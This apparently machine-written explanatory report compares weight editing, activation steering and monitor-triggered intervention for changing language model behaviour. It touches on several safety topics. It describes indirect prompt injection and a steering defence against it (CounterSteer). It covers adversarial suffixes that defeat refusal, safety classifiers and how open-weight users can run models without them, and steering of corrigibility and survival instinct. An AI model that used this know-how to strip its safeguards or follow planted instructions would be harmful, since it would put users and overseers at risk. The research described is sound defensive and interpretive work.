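# Choosing among weight editing, activation steering and conditional intervention to control a language model's behavior

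## How a language model's behavior can be changed after training

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine each continuation, and those numbers stay fixed while the model answers. Developers often want to adjust the behavior that training produced, for example to get shorter answers, fewer refusals of harmless questions, or no help with weapons. Three families of methods can do this after training. Weight editing permanently changes the weights. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations, the temporary numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Conditional intervention acts only when a detector signals a problem. A developer can also write an instruction into the prompt, which takes so little effort that the other three methods are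 worth using only when they offer an advantage over it.

### How text becomes activations

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which processes text through a stack of similar layers in order. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, gives the standard account. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model with 8 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

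Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

(The equations omit a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range.) This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. At layer 20, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The later layers work from that sum, and steering works because they also process any extra vector that someone adds to it.

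After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the entries of the matrices inside the blocks, and they are the same for every text. The activations are the vectors passed between blocks, and they differ from token to token.

### Why a behavior can have a direction

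A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes the features of a text as directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation vector as extending different distances along thousands of these directions at once, so one input might score high for "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak" together. The score for a direction d of length one is the dot product d·h, which measures how far the activation vector h extends along d.

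Behaviors can work the same way. To find a direction for brevity, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, wrote pairs of requests that differed only in an added instruction such as "The answer should be brief". They ran both versions through the model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, and averaged the differences:

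v = average of (h with the instruction − h without it)

Averaging over many requests cancels out what is specific to each topic and leaves the effect of the instruction. The result is a steering vector. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, found a refusal direction from a similar contrast. They appended openings such as "Sorry I can't" to one set of instructions and "Sure! Let me" to a copy of the same set, then took the main axis along which the activations differed.

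A steering vector is named after the prompts used to build it, so it needs testing to see whether it has the effect its name suggests. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions to avoid a certain word and found that adding it would make the word more likely. They had to build a vector for including the word and subtract that instead. Researchers also differ in what they mean by a linear direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims.

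### Shorter answers, three ways

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer more briefly. Weight editing replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW. The usual way to find ΔW is fine-tuning, which means further training, here on examples of short answers. Many small adjustments then add up to ΔW. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this more cheaply by training a small add-on to the matrices. Zhang and colleagues describe a more targeted version, which confines the update to selected parts of the model and looks for the ΔW that minimizes

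loss on the target behavior + λ × loss on the behavior to preserve

where λ sets how much the developer cares about leaving everything else as it was.

A developer who already has a brevity direction d can also write ΔW down directly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used

ΔW = a · d dᵀ W

on the matrices that write to the residual stream. In words: take what W would have written, measure how much of it lies along d, and write a times that much more. This is a rank-one edit, since it reads a single input direction and writes a single output direction. In five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of 3 to 14 billion parameters, it cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The test prompts already asked for a very brief summary, so the edit made the models respond more strongly to a request for brevity. It did not create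 brevity where there was none, and an edit of this form cannot, because it only scales a component that is already present. It was also delicate. The same full strength in every layer produced broken text in early trials, and the researchers had to tune the strength layer by layer.

Steering leaves W unchanged and replaces the activation vector h with h + αv while the model runs, where α is the steering strength. Stolfo and colleagues added their brevity vector at one layer, for every token, in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and asked it for a movie plot involving a dream, a fist fight and a superpower. The plot was 324 words long at strength 0, and 228, 203, 81 and 23 words long at strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40. The 23-word version was a single sentence that still included the dream, the fight and the superpower. Across 50 other prompts, greater strength also produced shorter answers.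 Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly.

The same arithmetic has a more pressing use in shortening the long working that reasoning models write out before they answer. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes several methods that take the difference between activations from verbose and concise reasoning and add it to the model's activations.

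Conditional intervention adds a test. The developer might want short answers to quick factual questions but full answers to questions about medication. The rule becomes:

h → h + αv if s(h) > θ; otherwise h stays as it is

Here s(h) is a score and θ is a threshold. Lee and colleagues computed the score from a second vector, c, which they extracted from contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. Their score amounts to the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c, so it is near 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same or opposite directions and near 0 when they are nearly perpendicular. Once the score passes the threshold, the steering vector stays on for the rest of the answer.

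Their own example was refusal, and it makes the need for a condition plain. With the refusal vector always on, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model refused to write a story romanticizing suicide, and it also refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition in place it still refused the first request and answered the second. (It answered badly, starting its list of countries with the European Union, but it answered.)

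The three methods are less separate than their formulas make them look. Some steering rules are exactly equivalent to a change in the weights. Conditional intervention only determines when to intervene, so the intervention itself must still be chosen.

### What happens when a monitor fires

A monitor is any detector that can trigger an intervention. It may read activations, as the score above does, often using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on them. Or it may be a separate model that reads the input or output text. When the monitor fires, the system can steer the model, refuse the request, cut off an answer partway through, or pass the request to another model.

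Most of these are in commercial use in Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same weights. Mythos 5 is available to vetted partners, while Fable 5 is available to the public with added classifiers that detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice. For developers using the API, the request is blocked and a reason is given, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* adds that, for the related Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, a block can also occur after the answer has begun. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

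The first version of that system card announced a different response to requests about building frontier language models. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would become less effective "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", a category that includes LoRA, and the user would not be told. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A detector was to trigger a change to the prompt, the activations or the weights, so the plan covered every method compared in this report. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that researchers were furious, largely about the secrecy, and that a day later Anthropic switched to a visible downgrade. The episode is poor evidence of how well any of the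 methods worked.

A monitor can raise an alarm on a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Lowering a given monitor's alarm threshold reduces false negatives but causes more false positives. The rarer harmful requests are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a monitor that catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless requests will raise almost 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

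Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a deliberately broad threshold that blocked almost all biology questions, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In the first days, according to Understanding AI, even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. By August Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Retraining can reduce false alarms and misses at once, which moving a threshold cannot do. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but gave no comparable figure for how much the classifier misses.

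### The baseline: just asking

The obvious way to get shorter answers is to put "be brief" in the prompt. Researchers treat prompting as the standard comparison for other methods. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always includes it because it is flexible and simple. In one example, the prompt gives an instruction to mention programming concepts, followed by the question "How can I make a cake?"

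Prompting is a strong alternative to activation steering. Stolfo and colleagues tested format instructions, such as answering in lowercase, on four small models. Without a written instruction, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. With a written instruction and no steering, compliance was between 60% and 90%. Adding steering to the instruction clearly raised compliance further in two of the four models, and it sometimes worked when the instruction alone had failed. For example, Phi-3 used the word "step" despite being told not to, but stopped when the researchers steered it away from the word.

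The broadest comparison so far supports the same conclusion. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each method brought out a target concept and how much it damaged fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety, among other things. No steering method brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt without also doing more damage. Most of the targets were topics or styles for the model to work into its answers, so the result may not apply to refusal, where the user may be trying to defeat the instruction. Prompting also has no numerical strength setting, so a developer can only change the wording, for example from "be brief" to "be very brief".

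### Four criteria, and who holds the weights

Making answers shorter is only part of the job, and four further questions separate the methods.

- **Side effects** are any changes other than the intended one. A brevity edit might also drop the safety warning from an answer about medication.
- **Reversibility** is how easily the developer can restore the old behavior, and whether later training by somebody else removes the change by accident. Zhang and colleagues class steering as transient and weight updates as lasting, which is a virtue or a fault depending on what the developer wants.
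- **Auditability** is whether an outsider can establish which change is in place and what it does. The hidden safeguards first planned for Fable 5 would have scored badly.
- **Resistance to circumvention** is how much work it takes to get the old behavior back against the developer's wishes, whether by rewording a request or by tampering with the model.

The ways someone can change a model's behavior, and the changes they can undo, depend largely on whether they have access to the weights. Fine-tuning requires the weights and their gradients, which show how to adjust each weight. Steering requires software that can read and change activations while the model runs. A customer who uses a model over the internet can normally do neither and can only reword the prompt. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do both. They can also run it without the steering vector or the monitor,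 because both are in the software around the model. A weight edit is stored in the model file itself, although further training can overwrite it.

A company can rely on monitors as long as its weights stay private. The classifiers on Fable 5 don't remove anything from the weights, and Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that a well-resourced state might access the biological capabilities of Mythos 5 without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

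Access also limits auditors, who can compare the weights from before and after a change only if they have both sets. Otherwise, they can only send prompts and study the answers. Researchers outside the large companies mostly lack the weights of commercial models, so they experiment on open-weight models, usually with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Applying their results to a system like Fable 5 is an extrapolation.

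## The case for writing the change into the weights

People who favor weight editing argue that a behavior the developer always wants belongs in the model itself. Steering vectors and monitors depend on the software around the model, while an edited model has the new behavior on any machine that loads it, and engineers don't have to remember to switch it on. If a developer publishes open weights, a weight edit is the only one of the three changes included in the download.

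Editing also adds no computation to a request. An edited matrix has the same shape as the one it replaces, so the model performs the same number of operations, whereas an instruction in the prompt adds tokens that the model has to process. Steering adds very little arithmetic. Adding a vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with roughly 8 billion multiplications for the rest of the model. A bigger problem for steering, which Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit*, is that fast serving programs expect a fixed sequence of operations, and changing the activations interrupts it. They concede that engineers could build support for it, so this argument gets weaker as serving software improves.

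Weight editing can also be more precise than steering. Ordinary steering pushes every token's activations the same way, whether or not the parts of the model at that point are involved in the behavior. An edit can be limited to the parts that produce the behavior.

Fine-tuning can also help a change persist within a conversation. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving open-weight models a personality, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving: standing instructions in the prompt, steering and fine-tuning. They tested eleven personalities in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. After telling the models, in eight different wordings, to drop any role-play and answer as themselves, they used a classifier to check which personality still came through. The prompted personalities often vanished. Steering held up well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma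 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuning did best on average.

A judge model also found the fine-tuned answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on which model was tested. When a user suggested that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered toward sarcasm degenerated into capitals and strings of hyphenated words, while the fine-tuned one gave an ordinary sarcastic reply. These figures may overstate fine-tuning's advantage, because Maiya and colleagues found the steering strength hard to tune, and their judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher whose answers the fine-tuned models had learned to imitate.

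### How the 2026 survey ranks the methods

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues compare three groups of methods. Targeted optimization is the confined fine-tuning described earlier. Amplitude manipulation turns a component's activation up or down, or sets it to zero. Vector arithmetic adds a direction, as steering does.

| Method | Strength of control | Side effects | Access needed | Cost | Main limitation |
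|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted optimization | High | Low | Weights and gradients | High | Depends on finding the right components |
| Amplitude manipulation | Moderate | Moderate | Activations or weights | Low | One component may serve several features |
| Vector arithmetic | Moderate | Moderate | Activations or weights | Low | Assumes that behaviors have separable directions |

They advise updating the weights when control has to be strong and lasting, and intervening at run time when low cost and easy deployment matter most. They add that run-time methods are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

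These grades are the surveyors' reading of the literature, and no single experiment compared the three groups. The "low" for side effects calls for particular caution. Zhang and colleagues justify it by noting that many targeted methods include a preservation term, but that term protects only what the developer included in the preservation data. The table also doesn't cleanly separate weight methods from activation methods, since vector arithmetic includes adding the difference between two sets of weights. The high cost is incurred only once, by whoever makes the edit, so a developer who serves millions of requests may hardly notice it.

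### How Steer2Edit turns a steering vector into an edit

Steer2Edit attacks the cost directly. It produces a weight edit from a steering vector by formula, with no gradients and no training.

Sun and colleagues begin much as someone building a steering vector would. For refusal, they collect refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary questions. They record what each attention block and each feed-forward block writes to the residual stream, average it over each set, and take the difference, which gives every block its own vector v. They then use v to identify which parts of the block already write in that direction and which write against it, instead of adding v to the activations.

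The parts in question are small. An attention block consists of several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel. A feed-forward block consists of thousands of neurons, each of which writes one fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is. Every head and every neuron has an output matrix W (for a neuron, a single column) that turns its input h into an output Wh. Steer2Edit gives each of them a rank-one update:

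ΔW = λ u kᵀ

For an input h, the update adds λ(k·h)u to the output. The vector u is the direction of the change, k determines which inputs cause it, and λ scales it.

Sun and colleagues require the edit to change the output only along v. A rank-one update can do this only if u points along v, so u is v scaled to length one.

**Choosing k.** A refusal edit should take effect when refusal is at stake and not when the user wants a recipe. The component's output already carries some information about this, because it extends further along v for some inputs than for others. The amount is v·Wh, which equals (Wᵀv)·h. The researchers choose the k whose effect rises and falls most closely with that amount, which is Wᵀv scaled to length one.

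Putting u and k back into the formula gives

ΔW = (λ / ‖Wᵀu‖) · u uᵀ W

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. This is the brevity edit that Glass and colleagues used, ΔW = a · d dᵀ W, except that every head and neuron now has a strength of its own. The earlier limit therefore applies here as well: the edit can only scale what a component already writes along v.

**Choosing λ.** Some components should change a lot and most should not change at all. Sun and colleagues score each one by

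g = cos(v, Wμ)

where μ is the component's average input. A score near 1 means that the component usually writes along v, a negative score means that it usually writes against v, and a score near 0 means that it has little to do with the behavior. They then choose all the strengths together to maximize

Σ gλ − ρ (β Σ |λ| + ((1 − β)/2) Σ λ²)

The first sum rewards changes to components with high scores. The rest is a penalty, in which ρ sets how expensive editing is overall and β sets how strongly the penalty favors a few edits over many small ones. The solution is a rule known as a soft threshold:

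λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρβ, 0) / (ρ(1 − β))

With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.8, which are within the range the researchers searched for attention heads in Llama 2 7B, the threshold ρβ is 0.16. A head that scores 0.10 falls below the threshold and keeps its original weights. A head that scores 0.20 gets λ = 1, and one that scores −0.24 gets λ = −2, which weakens or reverses its output along v.

How many components the edit leaves unchanged depends on the behavior. For refusal, the best edits changed a small number of heads, mostly in the later layers, and hardly changed the neurons. Truthfulness edits were also sparse, and in Gemma 2 2B most of the strengths were negative, so the gain seems to have come from weakening heads that promote false answers. In contrast, the best settings for shorter reasoning had low values of β and spread the edit over neurons in many layers. The argument from precision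 is therefore strong for refusal and truthfulness but fairly weak for shorter reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which were necessary. When they replaced the cosine in g with an unscaled dot product, layers with large activations dominated the edit, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote only 21 tokens of reasoning on average and got almost every answer wrong. When they set β to zero, which removes the threshold and lets every component change, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on unrelated tasks fell to zero.

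The formula needs tuning but no training. The researchers first searched 125 combinations of settings, discarding any that produced broken text on 20 simple prompts, and then ran a finer search. They report that the whole process takes minutes per model.

### What Steer2Edit gained, and over which rivals

The main experiments covered three behaviors, each in two models. For safety, Sun and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B harmful requests followed by suffixes designed to defeat refusal, and counted how often the models still refused. For truthfulness, they measured how often Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B gave a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. For reasoning, they counted the tokens that Qwen3 4B Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron 7B generated on mathematics, science and programming problems. They also tracked accuracy on ordinary tasks in every case, such as school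 mathematics and questions about code.

Sun and colleagues report that, at matched accuracy on ordinary tasks, Steer2Edit's lead over the strongest steering method was 17.2% for refusing attacks, 9.8% for truthfulness and 12.2% for shortening the reasoning. However, the edits also reduced accuracy. In Llama 2 7B, the refusal rate under attack rose from 49.9% to 88.2%, while average accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, refusal rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. Steering did worse, reaching at most 79.4% refusal for a similar overall loss of accuracy. A developer who needed the model to do arithmetic would probably reject both methods.

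In other cases, ordinary accuracy fell less. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that also accepts images, refusal under attack rose from 73.9% to 98.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. In Llama 3 8B, the truthfulness score rose from 40.3% to 53.1%, and ordinary accuracy fell three points. The loss depended partly on which model labeled the answers used to build the steering vector. When Claude Opus 4.6 labeled them instead of the smaller QwQ-32B, the truthfulness score reached only 50.6%, but ordinary accuracy did not fall.

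The headline gains are measured against three steering methods. Two of them, representation engineering and contrastive activation addition, add a fixed vector, and the third, ODESteer, adapts its intervention to the current activations. The comparison leaves out prompting, which was competitive with steering in the study by Yang and colleagues, so the gains don't show an advantage over a well-written instruction. This omission matters most for reasoning length, where asking for brevity is the obvious alternative, and less for attacks designed to make a model ignore its instructions.

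Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with other ways of changing weights, but on terms that favored their own method. They fine-tuned the models only on the small set of examples used for the steering vector, and they limited LoRA to rank one, the smallest possible, whereas Maiya and colleagues used rank 64. Full fine-tuning raised refusal but also made the models refuse harmless questions, and the rank-one LoRA had almost no effect. AlphaEdit, which was designed to correct facts and changes a single layer, moved the refusal rate of Llama 2 7B by only 0.4 points.

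The most revealing comparison is with AUSteer, a selective steering method that scales only chosen activation units while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On Llama 2 7B, one AUSteer setting reached 77.2% refusal with 30.2% ordinary accuracy, compared with 88.2% and 28.0% for Steer2Edit. AUSteer came much closer to Steer2Edit than block-level steering did. Some of Steer2Edit's advantage may therefore come from choosing components well, which a steering method can also do, rather than from storing the change in the weights. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these two explanations, because each method chose its own components.

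### Preventative steering: keeping a trait out of the weights

Steer2Edit starts from a finished model. Another technique uses a steering vector during training to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer conversations, some of them full of flattery. The model will learn the product details, but it may also learn to flatter.

The technique comes from research on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice ("evil"), sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Researchers build them from contrasting answers, much as for brevity, and subtracting one at run time suppresses the trait. Preventative steering does something that at first looks perverse. It adds the vector for the bad trait throughout fine-tuning:

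h → h + εv

Here ε is the steering strength. When training ends, the developer removes v and deploys the model as an ordinary set of weights.

Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training text more probable. If that text is malicious, one easy way to do this is to shift the activations along the "evil" direction. Adding v during training already produces that shift, so the weights should need to change less to produce it. When the developer removes v after training, the shift it caused disappears.

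In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) summarize the original persona vectors study, which they co-authored. Preventative steering suppressed unwanted traits even on training data that would normally produce them, and it largely preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. For the follow-up, they compared it with run-time steering by teaching Qwen2.5 7B a thousand facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to invent things. Both kinds of steering brought that tendency back to its original level. Run-time steering cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and damaged MMLU scores, while preventative steering kept accuracy at 79% and left MMLU scores intact.

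Other groups have since found the protection less complete. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on malicious answers and had a judge model score the results for malice from 0 to 100. Preventative steering cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3 on moderately malicious data and from 91.7 to 33.3 on extreme data. The score for making things up fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that this trait stayed at 70% or above in all three of their models, and that the method also changed how readily the models refused harmful requests. Both groups steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain part of the difference. MMLU scores held steady in Tang and colleagues' two Qwen models. In Llama 3.1 8B they ranged from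 58.0% to 62.9% across steering strengths, a spread of 4.9 points compared with the stated maximum of 2.1.

Greater strength gives more protection, but it can also stop the model from learning what the developer is fine-tuning it to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, so that an ideal defense would let the model learn the capitals but not the malice. Without any defense, 99.4% of the model's output was in capitals. This fell to 50.8% at a strength of 2, and at 3 or more the defense was nearly complete but also blocked the capitals.

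Their measurements only partly fit the usual explanation. If the vector merely accounted for the malice in the data, adding it should make the training text more predictable to the model. That happened only at strengths up to about 1. At a strength of 2 the text became less predictable, yet the protection was better. The researchers suggest that the vector then supplies more malice than is needed to fit the text, so training pushes the weights the other way. Consistent with this, the trained model's activations extended less far along the "evil" direction than the original model's. This push would also explain why preventative steering can reduce a trait that a model already has. But it can't be the only source of protection, because removing it from the training signal weakened the defense without eliminating it.

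Even here, prompting is a strong alternative. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to be malicious to the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards. Grant and colleagues found that it protected the Qwen model about as well as the vector did on extreme data. In Llama 3.1 8B it did far better, with a malice score of 0.9 compared with 55.8 for the vector. Preventative steering had a clear advantage only when the model showed the trait before training.

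### Does editing spread damage?

Critics of weight editing object that the weights in a single matrix help to produce answers on many subjects, from medicine to French grammar, so a change made for one purpose may degrade the model's other abilities, and repeated changes may ruin the model. Most of the evidence comes from knowledge editing, in which researchers correct individual facts, such as who is president of a country.

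The standard approach treats a feed-forward matrix as a lookup table. The activation for the last token of "United States" goes in as a key, and the matrix returns a value that leads the model towards a name. To correct the name, the editor computes a change to the matrix, ΔW, that gives this key a new value while changing the values of a large sample of other keys as little as possible.

Weight editing works well when done once, but repeated edits can ruin the model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making 10,000 corrections to Llama 3 8B. When the edits were applied in sequence, two leading methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, broke down after about 2,000. The corrections stopped working, and the model could no longer tell whether a film review was positive. When all 10,000 edits were computed jointly and applied at once, the corrections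 worked and the model kept its abilities.

The mathematical analysis by Liu and colleagues suggests why the methods failed in the order they did. A simple sequential method adds a change of roughly fixed size for each edit without accounting for earlier ones, so the total can grow in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit includes the earlier edits among the things to preserve, so its later changes shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the sum of that series still grows slowly without limit. For the joint solution, the bound on the total change doesn't grow with the number of edits. These are worst-case limits on the size of the weights and don't guarantee that the model's abilities survive. Liu and colleagues also derived a way to make edits one at a time that gives the same result as the joint solution at every step, apart from rounding errors. It carries forward a running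 summary of all the earlier keys.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the few directions that each weight matrix amplifies most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and the model's abilities decline as this happens. Protecting those directions preserved much of the model's general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

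Such successes don't always carry over to new conditions. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, MOSE, preserved general abilities through a long series of simple factual corrections. Later that year, *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on corrections written as free text, and Qwen2.5 7B fell to near-zero accuracy on three basic language tasks within 500 edits. With two other methods, it fell that far within only 100 edits. The new method in *ManiEdit* stayed within one or two points of the unedited model, but MOSE also did well in its own paper's tests, so this result may not hold under other conditions either.

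The objection is weaker for edits to behavior, as opposed to facts, than these collapses suggest. A developer who wants shorter answers or firmer refusals makes one edit, or a handful, and Steer2Edit computes the strengths of all its changes together. The evidence from knowledge editing is still a reason to avoid applying edits on top of one another. A company that adjusts its model every month would do better to keep the original weights and recompute a single combined edit than to edit the already edited model. Sun and colleagues tested refusal, truthfulness and brevity separately, so their results don't show whether behavior edits combine well.

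The tests behind the reassuring results are also rather easy. A model that has collapsed will fail to judge the tone of a film review, but a model can pass that test and still have lost much of its ability in other areas. After a single edit, the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Steer2Edit made much better at refusing still wrote fluent English but had lost nearly half of its accuracy in school mathematics.

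## The case for steering activations while the model runs

Advocates of steering point out that one model serves many users who want different things. A company that runs a homework site may want the model to give hints instead of answers, while one that sells a coding tool wants finished code, and either may change its mind later. Putting every preference into the weights would require an altered copy of the model for each customer. Steering lets the developer keep one model and adjust it for each request.

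A steering vector takes far less storage than an edited copy of the model. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a steering vector for one of its layers takes up about 8 kilobytes. A company could store vectors for fifty customers in less space than a typical photograph. LoRA weakens this argument because its add-ons are also separate files that serving software can swap between requests, though they are usually thousands of times larger than a vector.

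Steering can also treat parts of the same request differently. An AI agent that reads web pages may encounter instructions that an attacker planted in them, which is called indirect prompt injection. The software around the model can distinguish tokens that came from a web page from those that came from the user, but an edited weight matrix processes them all in the same way. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) finds a direction associated with obeying embedded instructions and subtracts it only from the activations of tokens that a tool returned, as the model reads them.

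Russinovich tested the method on five open-weight models of 8 to 106 billion parameters. The defense reduced the success rate of attacks not used to build the vectors from between 21% and 100%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 17%. The models kept at least 93% of their usefulness on harmless tasks, though they lost more when they had to reason about the steered text. The vector was much less reliable against a subtler attack, in which the agent makes a legitimate tool call but the attacker chooses the details, such as who receives a payment.

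### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

Most steering research builds on contrastive activation addition. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* and tested it on seven behaviors, including corrigibility, a model's willingness to let its developers change it.

**Paired examples.** The researchers began with multiple-choice questions. One asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. They made two copies of each question, one ending with the corrigible answer's letter and the other with the opposite answer's.

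They ran both copies of each question through the model, recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, and averaged the differences, much as in the brevity example. The copies differ only in that letter, and the effect of the letter itself cancels out in the average if the corrigible answer is (A) about as often as (B).

**Choice of layer.** Each layer yields its own vector, and most of these vectors work poorly. Early layers do not yet represent what the answer means, and a vector added at a late layer has little remaining processing to influence. When the researchers plotted the activations, the early layers separated the examples only by answer letter. About a third of the way through the model, the examples also began to separate by behavior. For refusal in Llama 2 7B, this happened abruptly at layer 10. The researchers then tested each layer's vector on 50 new questions, once adding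 it and once subtracting it. Layer 13 had the largest effect in the 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 usually did in the 13-billion-parameter model. The best layer has to be found again for each model. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) repeats the search at every layer of Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers also varied the steering strength. Human readers and GPT-4 both found that large values damaged the text, so the researchers kept to a modest range. Within that range, steering could still change written answers substantially. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, and recommended a balanced diet with the same vector subtracted.

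In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For survival instinct, the three figures were 0.35, 0.63 and 0.28. The sycophancy vector had the intended effect only when subtracted, which lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.56. Adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60.

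The method needs little data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors built from small samples with a reference vector built from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine between the two exceeded 0.95 on most datasets. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, so the agreement looks somewhat better than it would with fresh examples. A stable vector may still be useless, since averaging more examples reduces noise but can't produce a useful direction if the model doesn't have one.

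Building a vector is also quick. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. At that scale, few developers would choose a method to save fifteen minutes of processor time. Contrastive activation addition also saves memory because it runs the model forward without computing gradients, and this saving matters more for large models.

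### Learning the vector by gradient descent

Contrastive activation addition measures the average difference between a model's activations on two sets of texts. The researcher then adds this difference to the model's activations, hoping to change the output. Some of the difference may have no effect on later layers. The average may also miss a direction that would have a large effect but varies little in the examples.

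A learned vector avoids this problem because its training measures the effect on the output directly. The developer starts with an arbitrary vector v, adds it at the chosen layer, and runs the model on prompts that come with desired answers. Gradient descent then adjusts v to maximize

log-probability of the desired answers − λ × change in the model's other predictions

where λ sets the price of disturbing the model. The weights stay frozen throughout. In Llama 3.1 8B, training adjusts only the 4,096 entries of v, although computing the gradients still means working backward through all the layers above it.

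Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues from earlier experiments that learned vectors steer better than average differences and damage text quality less. However, the procedure is more complicated. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) lists more training, more settings to tune and less interpretability among the drawbacks of learned methods. A learned vector may be any direction that happened to score well, while an average difference can at least be traced to a set of examples that anyone can read.

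Training may also be unnecessary in some cases. A researcher can look for a feed-forward neuron that responds to the right kind of text and use the fixed vector it writes as a steering vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that vectors chosen this way steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods. The search for neurons used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity measure and needed no labeled examples.

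Hewitt's own experiments cast doubt on one of the main attractions of steering, the idea that increasing a vector's strength produces more of the same behavior. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength.

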